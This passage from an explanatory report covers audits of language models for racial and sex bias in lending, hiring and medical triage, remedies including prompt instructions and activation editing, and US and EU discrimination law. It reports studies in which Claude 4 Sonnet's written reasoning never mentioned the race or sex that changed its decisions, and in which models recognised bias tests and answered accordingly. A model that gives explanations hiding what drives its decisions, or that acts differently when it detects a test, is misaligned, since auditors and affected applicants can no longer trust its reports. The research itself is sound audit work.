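The largest gaps come from *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, November 2026), an audit of four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The researchers used real 2023 loan applications from census tracts (small statistical areas) with many black, Hispanic or Asian residents. They gave each model every application twice, once with its own tract and once with a mostly white tract of similar income level in the same metropolitan area, keeping the applicant's income, debts and loan the same. With 8,373 pairs and four versions of the instructions, they collected 267,936 answers across the four models.

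Three of the four models refused applications significantly more often with the minority tract than with the white one. The gap was widest for Hispanic tracts in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B refused 54.7% of applications with the original tract and 34.0% with the white one, a difference of 20.6 points before rounding. Its average gap across all states and groups was 12.0 points.

Mistral-7B had an average gap of only 0.6 points, but the reasons it gave for refusals differed. When it refused both versions of an application from a Hispanic tract in New York, it listed an average of 3.47 reasons for the original and 2.56 for the white-tract version. It listed "other", which an applicant can't fix or dispute, in 51.3% of refusals of the original and 7.7% of refusals of the white-tract version. A finance-trained version of Llama listed credit history more often in several minority-tract comparisons,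 although the prompts contained no credit history. Comparing only approval rates would not reveal these differences.

Agarwal and colleagues describe their study as a test of proxies, but the prompt stated the tract's minority population as a percentage, so the models did not have to infer it from a street or ZIP code. The first remedy for a lender whose prompt includes this percentage is to delete it. A real address carries a similar signal because of segregation, but only if the model associates the area with race. Bowen and colleagues' city experiment is closer to that situation, and approvals hardly changed in it.

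Other features of the design may have widened the gaps. The prompts had no credit score, so the tract made up more of the available information. The sample was also unusual because real lenders had refused every application in it. The models are far smaller than current frontier models, so the gap of 20.6 points is a reason for caution about careless prompts and small models, but not an estimate for the systems a large bank would probably buy.

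### Name audits of more capable models

More capable models have done much better in name audits. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and two open models, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3, on hiring, lending and medical triage. They fixed their main test before collecting data. They gave 12 profiles in each field 40 different names, and asked the models to rate applicants one at a time, to accept or reject them, or to rank four together. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

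This is good evidence against large name effects, but it does not exclude small ones. Black names received ratings 0.047 points higher on a five-point scale, just below the corrected threshold. For hiring, extra data ruled out a ranking penalty of more than about 0.05 places for black names. The audit was less sensitive in lending and triage, where it could easily have missed ranking penalties smaller than about 0.13 and 0.23 places, respectively. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released newer models, so an employer should test the version it plans to use.

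Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, reached a similar result with 17 models, some smaller and some older. They varied a patient's race and sex, either stated or cued by name, and none of 1,386 comparisons was statistically significant after correction. The choice of model mattered far more than the patient's identity. Depending on the model and its settings, the same white male patient received the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses. Their evidence is weaker for opioid decisions than for pain ratings because the first of their two studies could not rule out gaps of about 20 points.

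Language models also change their answers when the prompt stays the same. Young and Matthews therefore ran identical prompts repeatedly to measure how often the answers changed, and compared that rate with the rate when they changed the patient's identity. An audit without this baseline can mistake ordinary instability for discrimination. They also used several names per group, because with only one name an auditor can't separate the effect of the group from the effect of that particular name.

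### How the format of an audit creates a gap

Vohra and Ravikiran found that being first in a list of four improved an applicant's rank by 0.11 places, or 0.094 standard deviations. The largest difference between groups was 0.049 standard deviations. The data aren't enough to determine which effect is really larger, but an audit that listed white applicants first more often could make an effect of position look like an effect of race.

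Forbidding ties can make a model appear to discriminate when it compares résumés. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, had nine open models choose between pairs of résumés. When the prompt required a winner, the models mostly picked whichever résumé came first, and comparisons against Anglo-Australian candidates produced a selection-rate ratio of 0.39, at which an employer would appear to discriminate severely. When the researchers allowed ties, seven of the nine models declared a tie at least 94% of the time, and the apparent disadvantage disappeared.

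A model that ties applications differing only in the applicant's name is not necessarily fair. In Vohra and Ravikiran's audit, the models always tied four copies of one application that carried names from different racial groups, but they also always tied copies that differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. When asked what such a request was for, the models described it as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. To get useful rankings, the researchers spread the names over applications of different quality, and the models then described only 2% of the requests as bias tests.

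When different names are attached to different applications, differences in application quality can distort the comparison. In one of the study's side experiments, a reworded instruction seemed to lower the ratings of black names by 0.32 points, but the schedule had accidentally paired those names with weaker applications. When the researchers compared ratings of the same applications, the effect shrank to 0.01 points.

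### Dialect

People's writing reveals more about them than their names do. In 2024, Hofmann and colleagues reported in *Nature* that language models made covertly racist decisions about people based on dialect alone. Vohra and Ravikiran cite the study as finding that models respond more favorably to a stated identity than to the same identity conveyed indirectly. This finding raised the concern that developers had taught models to be careful with the word "black" and little else.

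Later work found that the measured direction of racial bias can depend on how race is signalled. Tonneau and colleagues sent 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice to three models, including GPT-5.2, and signalled race by label, name, dialect or earlier conversation. The right answer never depended on race. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, at least one signal suggested an advantage for black users and at least one other suggested a disadvantage. An auditor who used a single signal would have reached a different conclusion from the majority of signals about a third of the time. Dialect most often gave a different result from the other signals.

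OLMo 2, a small open model, never inferred that a user was black from African American Vernacular English, yet its answers differed more by dialect than those of either other model. Some of Tschantz's elements of proxy use are present: dialect can reveal race, the model's answers depend on dialect, and the result falls unequally on black users. But there is no sign that the model relies on dialect *because* it reveals race. It may respond only to grammar and vocabulary. This makes no difference to the person who gets worse advice, but it affects the remedy, since hiding race from this model would not help.

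A model's guess about race is only indirect evidence of what it represents internally, so OLMo 2 may still encode some association that it never outputs. Stating group membership can be more harmful than implying it. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) found that telling a model that somebody speaks a dialect increased bias more than writing in the dialect did.

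### Résumés with the names removed

Employers who remove names and nationalities from résumés hope to prevent such effects. Chen and Xiao tested whether a model could still infer applicants' backgrounds. They wrote 620 résumés for professional jobs in Sydney, all listing the same qualifications and languages. Most differed only in a closing section about community work and interests, written to suggest an Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese background.

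The models identified the intended background 75.7% of the time. They always succeeded with the most explicit cues, but their success with the faintest ones ranged from 8.6% to 69.0%. These rates depend on how obvious the researchers made the cues, so they don't measure how much an ordinary résumé reveals. The results still show that using software to delete fields is not enough to hide a candidate's background, because the cues were spread over ordinary sentences.

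The same models showed no detectable bias when they screened the résumés. Minority and Anglo applicants' scores differed by less than 0.13 points on a 100-point scale. The models could infer group membership from proxies, but they did not measurably use those proxies in screening. However, every résumé met all the mandatory criteria and most models shortlisted everyone, so the test provides little evidence about borderline applicants, for whom a slight preference would matter most.

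Language models can also add clues about group membership to the text they write. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) examined German résumés that language models had written. After the researchers anonymized the résumés and made the wording gender-neutral, gender was still easy to recover from a small, stable set of word choices, while ethnicity was only weakly recoverable. An applicant who asks a model to polish a résumé could therefore reveal their gender through words that look neutral.

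### Telling the model not to discriminate

The easiest correction is to add a sentence to the prompt. Bowen and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo to "use no bias", which eliminated the approval gap and cut the interest-rate gap from 0.35 points to 0.14. Agarwal and colleagues tried three longer instructions, which worked much less well. The table gives the average gap in refusal rates, in percentage points.

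| Instruction | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-Open-Finance-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 | 8.8 | 4.1 | 0.6 |
| Obey fair-lending law | 10.3 | 9.2 | 6.8 | 0.7 |
| Ignore the neighbourhood | 5.6 | 8.2 | 4.6 | 0.1 |
| Act as a fair-lending examiner | 14.1 | 9.7 | 3.8 | 1.8 |

No instruction helped every model substantially. The instruction to obey the law also made the reasons less useful. With it, models gave "Other" as a reason significantly more often for minority tracts in 35 of 60 comparisons, up from 20 without it. The researchers sent these instructions in a chat format that three of the models had not been trained on, which may have made the instructions less effective.

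The format is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because instructions have failed in commercial models too. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) confirmed that anti-bias instructions nearly eliminated racial gaps in simple hiring prompts. But when they added realistic details, such as a description of Meta's culture from its careers page, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured black candidates by 6 to 9 points despite the same instructions. Deleting the page's language about diversity did not remove the gap. The mortgage studies found bias in the opposite direction, so a team can't assume it knows which group a model will disadvantage.

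The model's explanations didn't reveal the bias either. The researchers examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's race or sex, and its written reasoning never mentioned race or sex.

### Editing the model's internal representation

Karvonen and Marks' own correction works inside the network. At each layer, a language model represents text as long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers collect activations for prompts about white and black people, average each group, and take the difference between the averages. After rescaling, this gives a direction u along which the model's representation of race varies. For an activation v, the product ⟨v, u⟩ measures its position along that direction, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions. The edit is

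v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b) · u.

For example, if the two averages were 2 and 6, the edit would move every activation to the midpoint, 4, along that direction and leave the rest unchanged. The same procedure applies to sex. It resembles Pope and Sydnor's method of giving everyone the population average of A, except that A is a direction in the network instead of a column in the data.

The edit reduced the gaps in four open models to below 2.5 points, and usually below 1. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership of an alumni network at a historically black college, although the researchers had found the direction using simple synthetic prompts. This is evidence that the models were responding to race and not just to the college's prestige. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

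This edit requires access to the network, so an employer that rents a closed model can't make it. The edit may also work less well for other tasks. *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025) found that racial bias was harder to remove than gender bias because it was entangled with the model's basic ability to recognize demographic groups. One intervention reduced racial bias for technical jobs but sometimes increased it for manual ones.

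A language model that makes equal decisions across racial groups may still represent race internally. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, gave Google's Gemma 3 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in a typically black or white name. Its decisions showed no racial gap, but the internal difference between the two versions grew through most of the network. Amplifying that difference and adding it back at a middle layer reversed nearly all of the decisions they targeted. Applying it in the opposite direction had much less effect.

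The researchers multiplied the average difference by 5 to 40, far beyond the effect of a name alone. The experiment therefore doesn't show that ordinary applicants are at risk, though it does show that the model's fairness depends on suppressing information it still has. The researchers could also make the model discriminate by retraining fewer than 6,000 parameters, so a lender that adapts a model to its own data should repeat the audit afterwards.

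### Which fairness definitions carry over to text

Demographic parity is the easiest fairness criterion to apply to language models, because it requires only groups and decisions. In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) calculated the difference between the highest and lowest rates at which GPT-5.4 chose an action when playing characters from different groups. They found 506 everyday scenarios with a significant gap, but they had searched for such scenarios, so the number doesn't indicate how common bias is. Their measure also concerns how a model portrays groups, whereas an auditor checking a lender needs the decisions about its actual applicants, along with their recorded or estimated groups.

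Equal opportunity and calibration within groups also keep their meaning, but measuring them requires real repayment outcomes, which invented applicants don't have. The refusals in Agarwal and colleagues' data can't substitute for these outcomes, because they record a lender's past decisions rather than whether applicants repaid. Calibration also requires a score, which an auditor with access to the model can derive from the relative probabilities it assigns to "approve" and "deny". A lender with such a score and a record of A could also set a threshold for each group.

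Treatment parity is harder to define for free text because it compares people with the same X, and in free text the protected attribute is part of X. An auditor can swap a label or a name and require the same decision, but changing the dialect means rewriting the whole request, and there is no rule for deciding whether the two versions still have the same meaning. Passing a name test shows only that those names don't affect the model's decisions in those prompts.

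A name swap tests only a small part of counterfactual fairness, since a person's school, neighbourhood and way of writing may also depend on their group. To test the rest, an auditor would need a causal model of what shapes people's writing. *Test-Time Fairness and Robustness in Large Language Models* shows that the standard technique of adding counterfactual versions of the text does not meet requirements for individuals when applied to a trained model, and proposes a different criterion, stratified invariance.

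A lender can avoid some of these difficulties by using the language model only to extract facts, such as income and length of employment, and passing them to an ordinary classifier. The earlier tests and corrections then apply to the classifier, because its inputs are columns again. The extraction step still needs its own audit, because a model that extracts different facts from the same payslip when the name changes would pass the error to the classifier.

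## What the law asks in each setting

The same anti-discrimination laws apply to a lender's decisions whether it assesses applications with a language model or an ordinary classifier. Legislators wrote most of these laws before machine learning was common, and the laws distinguish between types of discrimination rather than between models' inputs. Direct discrimination, called disparate treatment in the US, means treating someone worse because of a protected attribute. Indirect discrimination, or disparate impact, means applying a neutral rule that burdens one group more. A firm can defend indirect discrimination by showing that the rule serves a good enough purpose, but this kind of defence is seldom available for direct discrimination, however accurate the model is.

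Giving a model a protected attribute is usually direct discrimination, and giving it proxies is usually indirect discrimination. However, American law lets some models receive some protected attributes, and both legal systems treat certain proxies as direct discrimination. Neither system has a simple rule for a model that learned from a protected attribute but no longer receives it.

### When an American model receives the attribute

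Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) in 1974 to stop lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status, and added race, religion, national origin and age, among other grounds, in 1976. Regulation B, which implements the act, bars lenders from considering race or sex in any aspect of a credit transaction. The lender in Case 1 therefore can't give its model each applicant's race, even if that would make every score correct. But a statistically sound scoring system may use age, as long as it doesn't count age against applicants who are 62 or older.

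Accuracy is no defence in employment either. In *City of Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), a city utility made its female employees pay about 15% more into the pension fund than men because women live longer on average. The Supreme Court accepted that difference but held that the utility had broken Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law on job discrimination, because the act protects individuals and many women don't outlive the average man.

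Public bodies must also comply with the Constitution, under which courts review racial classifications more strictly than classifications by sex. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use a COMPAS score that took sex into account, because including sex made the score more accurate. A score that took race into account for the same reason would probably be unconstitutional.

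Hospitals have had more freedom. A federal health rule adopted in 2024 required hospitals and other providers that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to identify which of their decision tools use race, sex, age or similar attributes, and to reduce any resulting risk of discrimination. The rule did not ban the use of race in clinical algorithms.

Applying a separate threshold to each group requires using the attribute when making the decision, so the same bans apply. In the 1980s, public employment offices reported applicants' scores on a federal aptitude test as percentiles within their own racial group. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 expressly banned adjusting scores on employment-related tests, or using different cut-offs, by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. A hiring model's score very probably counts as a test result under the Act, which would bar American employers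 from using the most accurate way to achieve parity.

### Proxies and intent

A model without A satisfies treatment parity, but the firm can still be liable for disparate treatment if someone chose a neutral input in order to target a group. The leading case on intent is *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979). Massachusetts gave military veterans an absolute preference for many state jobs. More than 98% of the state's veterans were men, and the legislators must have known that the preference would hurt women. The Supreme Court upheld the preference because Feeney had not shown that the state acted at least partly "because of" the harm to women, and not merely "in spite of" it.

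On this test, the blind lender commits no disparate treatment in Case 1 or Case 2, because it uses the district to predict repayment and accepts the effect on group b. In Case 1 the model relies on the district because of its statistical link with the group, but no person chose the district for that reason. Weerts and colleagues observe that most scholars have therefore assumed that leaving A out is enough to avoid disparate treatment, except in the rare case where someone deliberately picks variables to disadvantage a group.

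The law is less clear when the lender learns from an audit that the district is useful only as a proxy for race, and keeps using it. *Feeney* suggests that this knowledge alone does not establish a discriminatory purpose. A court might still infer one if the lender had rejected an equally profitable input that did not have the same effect.

### The three stages of a disparate-impact case

Disparate impact began with *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power required a high-school diploma or a passing score on a general intelligence test for certain jobs. Both requirements disproportionately excluded black applicants and employees, and neither was significantly related to job performance. The lower courts had found no discriminatory intent, but the Supreme Court held that Title VII also covers practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation".

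Congress wrote the disparate-impact doctrine into Title VII in 1991, with a burden of proof that shifts back and forth between the two sides. In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the rest of the federal government on what the law means, proposed a much narrower reading of each stage (*Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*, 2026).

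| Stage | Title VII since 1991 | Office of Legal Counsel's reading |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The plaintiff shows an effect | A particular practice causes a disparate impact | The practice itself must be the cause, not outside factors or the employer's other practices, and the plaintiff must show this from the first pleading |
| 2. The employer justifies the practice | It is job-related and consistent with business necessity | It is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose, and courts should presume that job requirements qualify |
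| 3. The plaintiff offers an alternative | The employer refuses an equally effective practice with less impact | The plaintiff needs specific evidence that such a practice is available |

Suppose a court applied the 1991 version to the lender with two districts. The plaintiff would pass the first stage easily. The lender approves 20% of group b and 80% of group a, a ratio of 0.25. Federal hiring guidelines from 1978 treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. The plaintiff can also name the practice, since district is the only input. That would be harder with forty inputs, though Title VII lets a court treat a whole decision process as one practice if its parts can't be separated.

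At the second stage, the lender would show that applicants in North repay at 86% and those in South at 74% (Case 1), or at 90% and 70% (Case 2). In Case 1, the plaintiff's best answer is to refit the model with the group included, which leaves the district with no predictive value. The lender's justification would then be that race predicts default, which a court could well reject as a business necessity. In Case 2, the same test would support the lender.

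The third stage is difficult for the plaintiff in both cases. In Case 2, a blind rule with equal approval rates isn't equally effective, because 400 of the 500 loans are repaid instead of 450. In Case 1, removing the inference from the score reduces the profit to zero. The plaintiff would have to identify information that the lender hasn't collected, such as income, and show that it predicts repayment as well with less effect on group b. Both sides need data on the applicants' groups to argue this stage properly, which is a good reason for a lender to keep or estimate such data for audits.

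The Office of Legal Counsel's view would further reduce the lender's legal risk. The office argues that nearly every hiring practice affects some group more than another, so an employer who fears liability has a reason to monitor and adjust the racial balance of its results. The Constitution bars the government from ordering employers to discriminate by race and, in the office's view, from pressuring them to do so. The office concludes that disparate-impact liability is lawful only as a way to "smoke out intentional discrimination".

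This worry about incentives is reasonable. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven threw out the results of a firefighter promotion exam because white candidates had done better, and the Supreme Court ruled against the city. But the office's remedy fits poorly with the statute, because "necessity" is an odd word for a practice that is merely convenient. The office also presumes that aptitude tests are job-related, although the general intelligence test in *Griggs* turned out to be unrelated to the job.

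### Federal rules in late 2026

The opinion is part of a wider retreat from disparate-impact liability. An executive order of April 2025 made it federal policy to eliminate this liability as far as possible, and the agencies have since been rewriting their rules. The result differs between lending, housing and employment because the statutes differ and the Supreme Court has ruled on only some of them.

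In lending, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), provides that ECOA does not authorize disparate-impact liability. The rule took effect on 21 July 2026 (Husch Blackwell, *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*). Under the new official comment, reproduced in NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, a neutral criterion violates the act only if someone designed or applied it as a proxy to favour or disadvantage people based on a protected attribute. This is close to the *Feeney* test, and a model that found its own proxies would almost never violate the act under this standard.

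The CFPB relies on the wording of the act, which doesn't mention effects. Opponents can cite a 1976 Senate report that described *Griggs* as a guide for applying the act, and the nearly 50 years in which Regulation B followed that report. The Supreme Court has never decided the question. In Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule*, a former CFPB official called the rule an open invitation for big banks and tech firms to discriminate by race, and hoped that courts would reject it.

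The same rule restricts the main exception that let lenders use A. ECOA allows "special purpose credit programs" for people who would otherwise be unlikely to get credit or get it on worse terms, and these programs could require borrowers to share a protected characteristic. For-profit lenders may no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex as that characteristic.

Mortgages are different because the Fair Housing Act also covers them. In *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), the Supreme Court held that this act allows disparate-impact claims, and no agency can overrule that decision. In January 2026, the Department of Housing and Urban Development, or HUD (2026), proposed to remove its disparate-impact regulations, including a burden-shifting test from 2013. Lehman (2026) explains in *What HUD’s Disparate Impact Proposal Means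 for Housing Justice* that if HUD finalizes the proposal, courts will have to decide such claims without regulations to guide them. HUD has also told its staff to prioritize intentional discrimination, according to the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability*.

The lender's legal risk therefore depends on the type of credit. Group b can still bring a disparate-impact claim in federal court if the 1,000 applicants want mortgages. The CFPB's rule removes that claim for credit cards, personal loans and ordinary car loans, unless a court rejects the rule. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) lists these products among those the change will affect most.

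In employment, disparate impact remains in the statute, but the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) has largely stopped enforcing it. The EEOC planned to close almost all charges that rested only on disparate impact by 30 September 2025, after which workers could sue on their own, according to an internal memo described in Paretti's *EEOC to Close Investigations of Disparate Impact Discrimination*. On 28 October 2026, the EEOC rescinded its 2012 guidance on arrest and conviction records. The 1978 hiring guidelines were still in effect in June, when the Office of Legal Counsel declared the EEOC's approach unconstitutional. The EEOC has since sent a proposal to rescind the guidelines to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

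The DOJ opinion does not amend Title VII or bind courts, as Sullivan & Cromwell's *DOJ Issues Opinion on Disparate-Impact Liability* (2026) points out, and private and state-law claims survive it. A later administration could also withdraw it. Still, the opinion leaves employers unsure whether to keep testing their hiring tools for disparate impact, as Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) describes. Stopping seems unwise, because an employer that doesn't measure its results can't defend itself against a private lawsuit or notice a proxy that its model has learned.

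### Correcting a gap after the Harvard ruling

A firm can face legal risk for harming a disadvantaged group and also for trying to reduce that harm, because its correction may count as disparate treatment of everyone else.

In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court ruled the race-conscious admissions programmes at Harvard and the University of North Carolina unlawful. A college may still consider what an applicant writes about how race affected their life, if it bears on that person's character or abilities. A college would almost certainly break the law today if it used the race-aware algorithm from Kleinberg and colleagues' simulation, which admitted a more diverse and academically stronger class. The ruling applies directly to public bodies and to institutions that receive federal money, but it has made private employers and lenders more cautious too.

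The Court did not decide whether a college may pursue diversity through neutral criteria. Thomas Jefferson High School for Science and Technology, a selective public school in Virginia, had already dropped its entrance exam and reserved places for the top students at each middle school in its area. Asian American students' share of offers fell from 73% to 54%. A federal appeals court upheld the policy in 2023, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2024. It also declined to hear a case about Boston, which had distributed places at its selective schools by zip code for a year.

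Much of the disagreement about the Virginia school is over which baseline to use. The appeals court compared Asian American applicants with other applicants and found that they still did better than average, submitting about 49% of applications and receiving 54% of offers. Justice Alito, who wanted the Supreme Court to take the case, compared them with their own results under the old policy. Anyone who replaces one model with another faces the same choice. A group can have the highest approval rate under the new model and still get hundreds fewer approvals than it did under the old one.

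The federal government has sided with Alito. In a July 2025 memorandum to all federal agencies on discrimination by recipients of federal funding, the Attorney General warned against "unlawful proxies", such as recruitment that targets areas or institutions chosen mainly for their racial or ethnic composition. The recommendations are not binding, but an institution that ignores them could put its funding at risk. The Office of Legal Counsel went further in 2026, writing that neutral actions taken to change the racial balance are intentional discrimination against whichever group loses. It cited Alito's dissent among other authorities, but a dissent is not law, and the appeals courts had ruled the other way.

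In practice, an intent test would catch corrections more often than harms, even though it looks even-handed. A model learns disparities from past records without anyone intending it, while almost everybody who corrects a disparity does so on purpose and usually leaves documents that explain why.

Blind parity is especially vulnerable to this argument. Lenders have adopted it partly to avoid using race directly, but a blind lender who records which newspaper applicants read, and uses it to approve more of group b, has chosen a neutral input in order to change the racial balance. This is less accurate than using group thresholds and, in the government's view, no better.

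### Training with the attribute and deciding without it

No American statute deals specifically with a model that learns from A but doesn't receive it when making a decision. Supporters of such models can cite *Ricci*, where the majority wrote that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity regardless of race. New Haven erred by discarding the results after seeing who had passed. Training happens before anybody applies, so it looks more like designing a test than discarding its results. The ban on adjusting test scores is also easier to avoid if the model has not yet produced any scores.

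The counterargument is that it makes little difference to the applicant whether a model uses the protected attribute in training or at decision time. Lipton and colleagues argued that if the inputs reveal the group, a model trained for parity can reproduce almost exactly the decisions made by setting a separate threshold for each group.

A method's legal status probably depends more on its purpose than on when it uses A. Measuring a finished model's results by group is the safest use, because it changes nobody's decision. Regulation B lets lenders ask about protected attributes to test their own compliance. Choosing the less harmful of two equally accurate models is a little riskier, though the third stage of a disparate-impact case gives lenders good reason to make that choice. The averaging method of Lindholm and colleagues uses A to stop the model from inferring the group, so a lender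 could present it as enforcing colour-blindness. A parity constraint directly targets the number of approvals in each group and would be the hardest to defend.

Even averaging carries some legal risk for lenders, because Regulation B's ban covers "any aspect" of a credit transaction. A lender could argue that fitting a model to old loans is not part of a new applicant's transaction. That seems a fair reading, but relying on it would still be risky.

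### Illinois, California and Colorado

State laws have become more important as federal enforcement has shrunk. In September 2026, 14 state attorneys general affirmed in guidance that federal and state civil rights protections remain enforceable in housing, lending, employment, education and healthcare, according to the advocacy group NFHA (2026).

Illinois has the most specific rule about a proxy. An amendment to its Human Rights Act, in force since 1 January 2026, makes it a civil rights violation for an employer to use AI that has the effect of discriminating on the basis of a protected class, or to "use zip codes as a proxy for protected classes". Pearlman, an employment lawyer, says Illinois was one of the first states to ban this expressly. Employers must also give notice when they use AI in hiring, promotion, discipline and similar decisions.

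The wording leaves unclear whether an employer may use zip codes at all. A cautious employer would read it as a complete ban, since zip codes nearly always carry some information about race. But the words "as a proxy" would then be redundant, and an employer that uses zip codes to estimate commuting times could argue that it isn't using them as a proxy. On a narrower reading, the ban covers only zip codes that predict job performance through their link with a protected class, as in Case 1. On the narrowest, it covers only employers who chose them for that purpose. Legislators probably wanted more than this, because intentional discrimination was already illegal.

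The ban also mentions only zip codes. A model could instead use census tracts or street names, which could reveal race more precisely, although the clause on discriminatory effects should still cover it. The statute lets the Illinois Department of Human Rights write rules, but the topics that Pearlman quotes all concern when, how early and by what means employers must give notice. Rules on those topics would leave the meaning of "proxy" to the courts.

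California's employment regulations on automated decision systems, in force since October 2025, define a proxy as a characteristic or category closely correlated with a protected basis. The definition depends only on this correlation, so it applies however the model uses the input. It gives no figure for "closely", so the lender's district, with a correlation of 0.6, might or might not qualify. An employer that uses a proxy breaks the law only if that use discriminates and no defence applies. Tests for bias can count in the employer's favour, depending on their quality and how recent they are, and a failure to test can count against it.

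Colorado has gone furthest on testing, through its regulation of insurance. A 2021 law bars insurers from using external consumer data, algorithms and predictive models in ways that unfairly discriminate by race, sex and other attributes. In 2023, the state's insurance division published a draft rule that would make life insurers estimate applicants' race from names and addresses, then compare approval rates and premiums by estimated race. If a gap was statistically significant and at least 5 percentage points for approvals or 5% for premiums, the insurer would have to look for the variables causing it. Because these race estimates can exaggerate or hide a gap, a fixed threshold would produce some false alarms and miss some real disparities.

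Colorado also passed a general AI Act in 2024. The original text required firms to use reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination in important decisions, to carry out impact assessments, and to offer a right of appeal. It exempted systems that firms used only to test themselves for discrimination. Lawmakers postponed the act in 2025 before it took effect, so the 2024 text may not reflect a firm's current duties.

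### European Union: criteria inseparable from the attribute

Under European law, a firm that treats somebody worse on grounds of sex or ethnic origin commits direct discrimination even if nobody there intended to discriminate. More proxies can therefore count as direct discrimination in Europe than in the United States.

The central case is *Dekker* (1990). A Dutch training centre judged Elisabeth Dekker the best candidate for a job but refused to hire her because she was pregnant and its insurer would not cover the cost of her leave. The Court of Justice held that this was direct sex discrimination, since only women can be refused a job because of pregnancy. It made no difference that all the other candidates were women.

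Most women in any group of applicants are not pregnant, so pregnancy would score low as an indicator of sex on an average measure such as mutual information. But everyone the rule excludes is a woman. *Dekker* therefore fits Sharma's proposal to judge an input by its most revealing value much better than it fits a test based on correlation.

Whether a value reveals a protected attribute can also depend on context. In the British case *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), a council gave free swimming to people who had reached the state pension age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men. Mr and Mrs James were both 61, but only he had to pay. The House of Lords held that this was direct discrimination, although the council had only wanted to help pensioners. Between the ages of 60 and 64, whether someone had reached pension age identified their sex exactly.

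Weerts and colleagues use this line of cases to argue that some models discriminate directly without receiving the protected attribute. Under their test, the model must contain a criterion, or a combination of criteria, that is inextricably linked to the attribute, and must apply it in a way that leaves somebody worse off. If a claimant proves both, the firm usually can't justify the result. A ride-hailing company whose face recognition makes more errors for some groups could defend itself against a claim of indirect discrimination by arguing that the system is the only feasible way to keep passengers safe, but it couldn't use that defence against a claim of direct discrimination.

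A credit model that marks down applicants with the value "wife" in the Adult data would be an obvious case for the test, since nearly everyone with that value is a woman. But three men also have it, which makes the test hard to apply, because a judge could treat them as recording errors or as proof that the link is not inextricable. Weerts and colleagues admit that the Court of Justice has decided such cases by intuition and not always consistently, and they offer their test as a way to find the clearest violations. A model that passes it could still discriminate directly in some other way.

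The lender's district would not meet this test, because a fifth of the people in South belong to group a, but under *CHEZ* (2015) the lender might still be liable. In that case, an electricity company in the Bulgarian town of Dupnitsa mounted its meters six or seven metres above the ground in a mainly Roma district, too high for customers to read, and at about 1.7 metres elsewhere. The company said it did this because of tampering. Anelia Nikolova, who complained, ran a shop in the district and was not Roma. The Court of Justice held that she could still rely on the law, and that the practice would be direct discrimination if the company had adopted or kept it for reasons related to the ethnic origin of most of the residents.

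Using a district can therefore be direct discrimination even if the district doesn't match the group exactly, as long as ethnicity is the reason for the treatment. When a person makes the decision, a court can look for prejudice in what managers said. It is much harder to identify the reason for a model's decision. In Case 1, the district lowers applicants' scores only because of the group that mostly lives there, which is the closest a model comes to treating people differently because of ethnicity. In Case 2, the district's effect has no such connection to the group. European courts could count Case 1 as direct discrimination and not Case 2, but they would have to extend *CHEZ* to do so.

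If the treatment isn't direct discrimination, the lender must show that using the district is an appropriate and necessary way to reach a legitimate aim. In *CHEZ*, the Court told the Bulgarian judge to check whether less restrictive measures could prevent tampering and, if not, whether the harm to residents was still disproportionate. A lender that could easily have asked for applicants' incomes would have a weak case that using the district was necessary.

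### Insurance and positive action

*Test-Achats* (2011) is Europe's counterpart to *Manhart*. An EU directive had let member states allow insurers to charge men and women different premiums where reliable statistics showed different risks. The Court of Justice struck down this exception, so a premium that uses sex directly is unlawful even when it is accurate.

The European Commission's guidelines on the ruling deal with proxies more directly than most law does. Insurers may use factors that correlate with sex, such as a car's engine size, as long as they are true risk factors in their own right. An insurer can check this by fitting its model with and without sex, the same test that separates Case 1 from Case 2. Most real inputs will keep only some of their weight once the model includes sex, and the guidelines set no threshold for how much they must keep. The averaging formula avoids this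 problem by keeping the part of each factor's effect that doesn't come from inferring sex.

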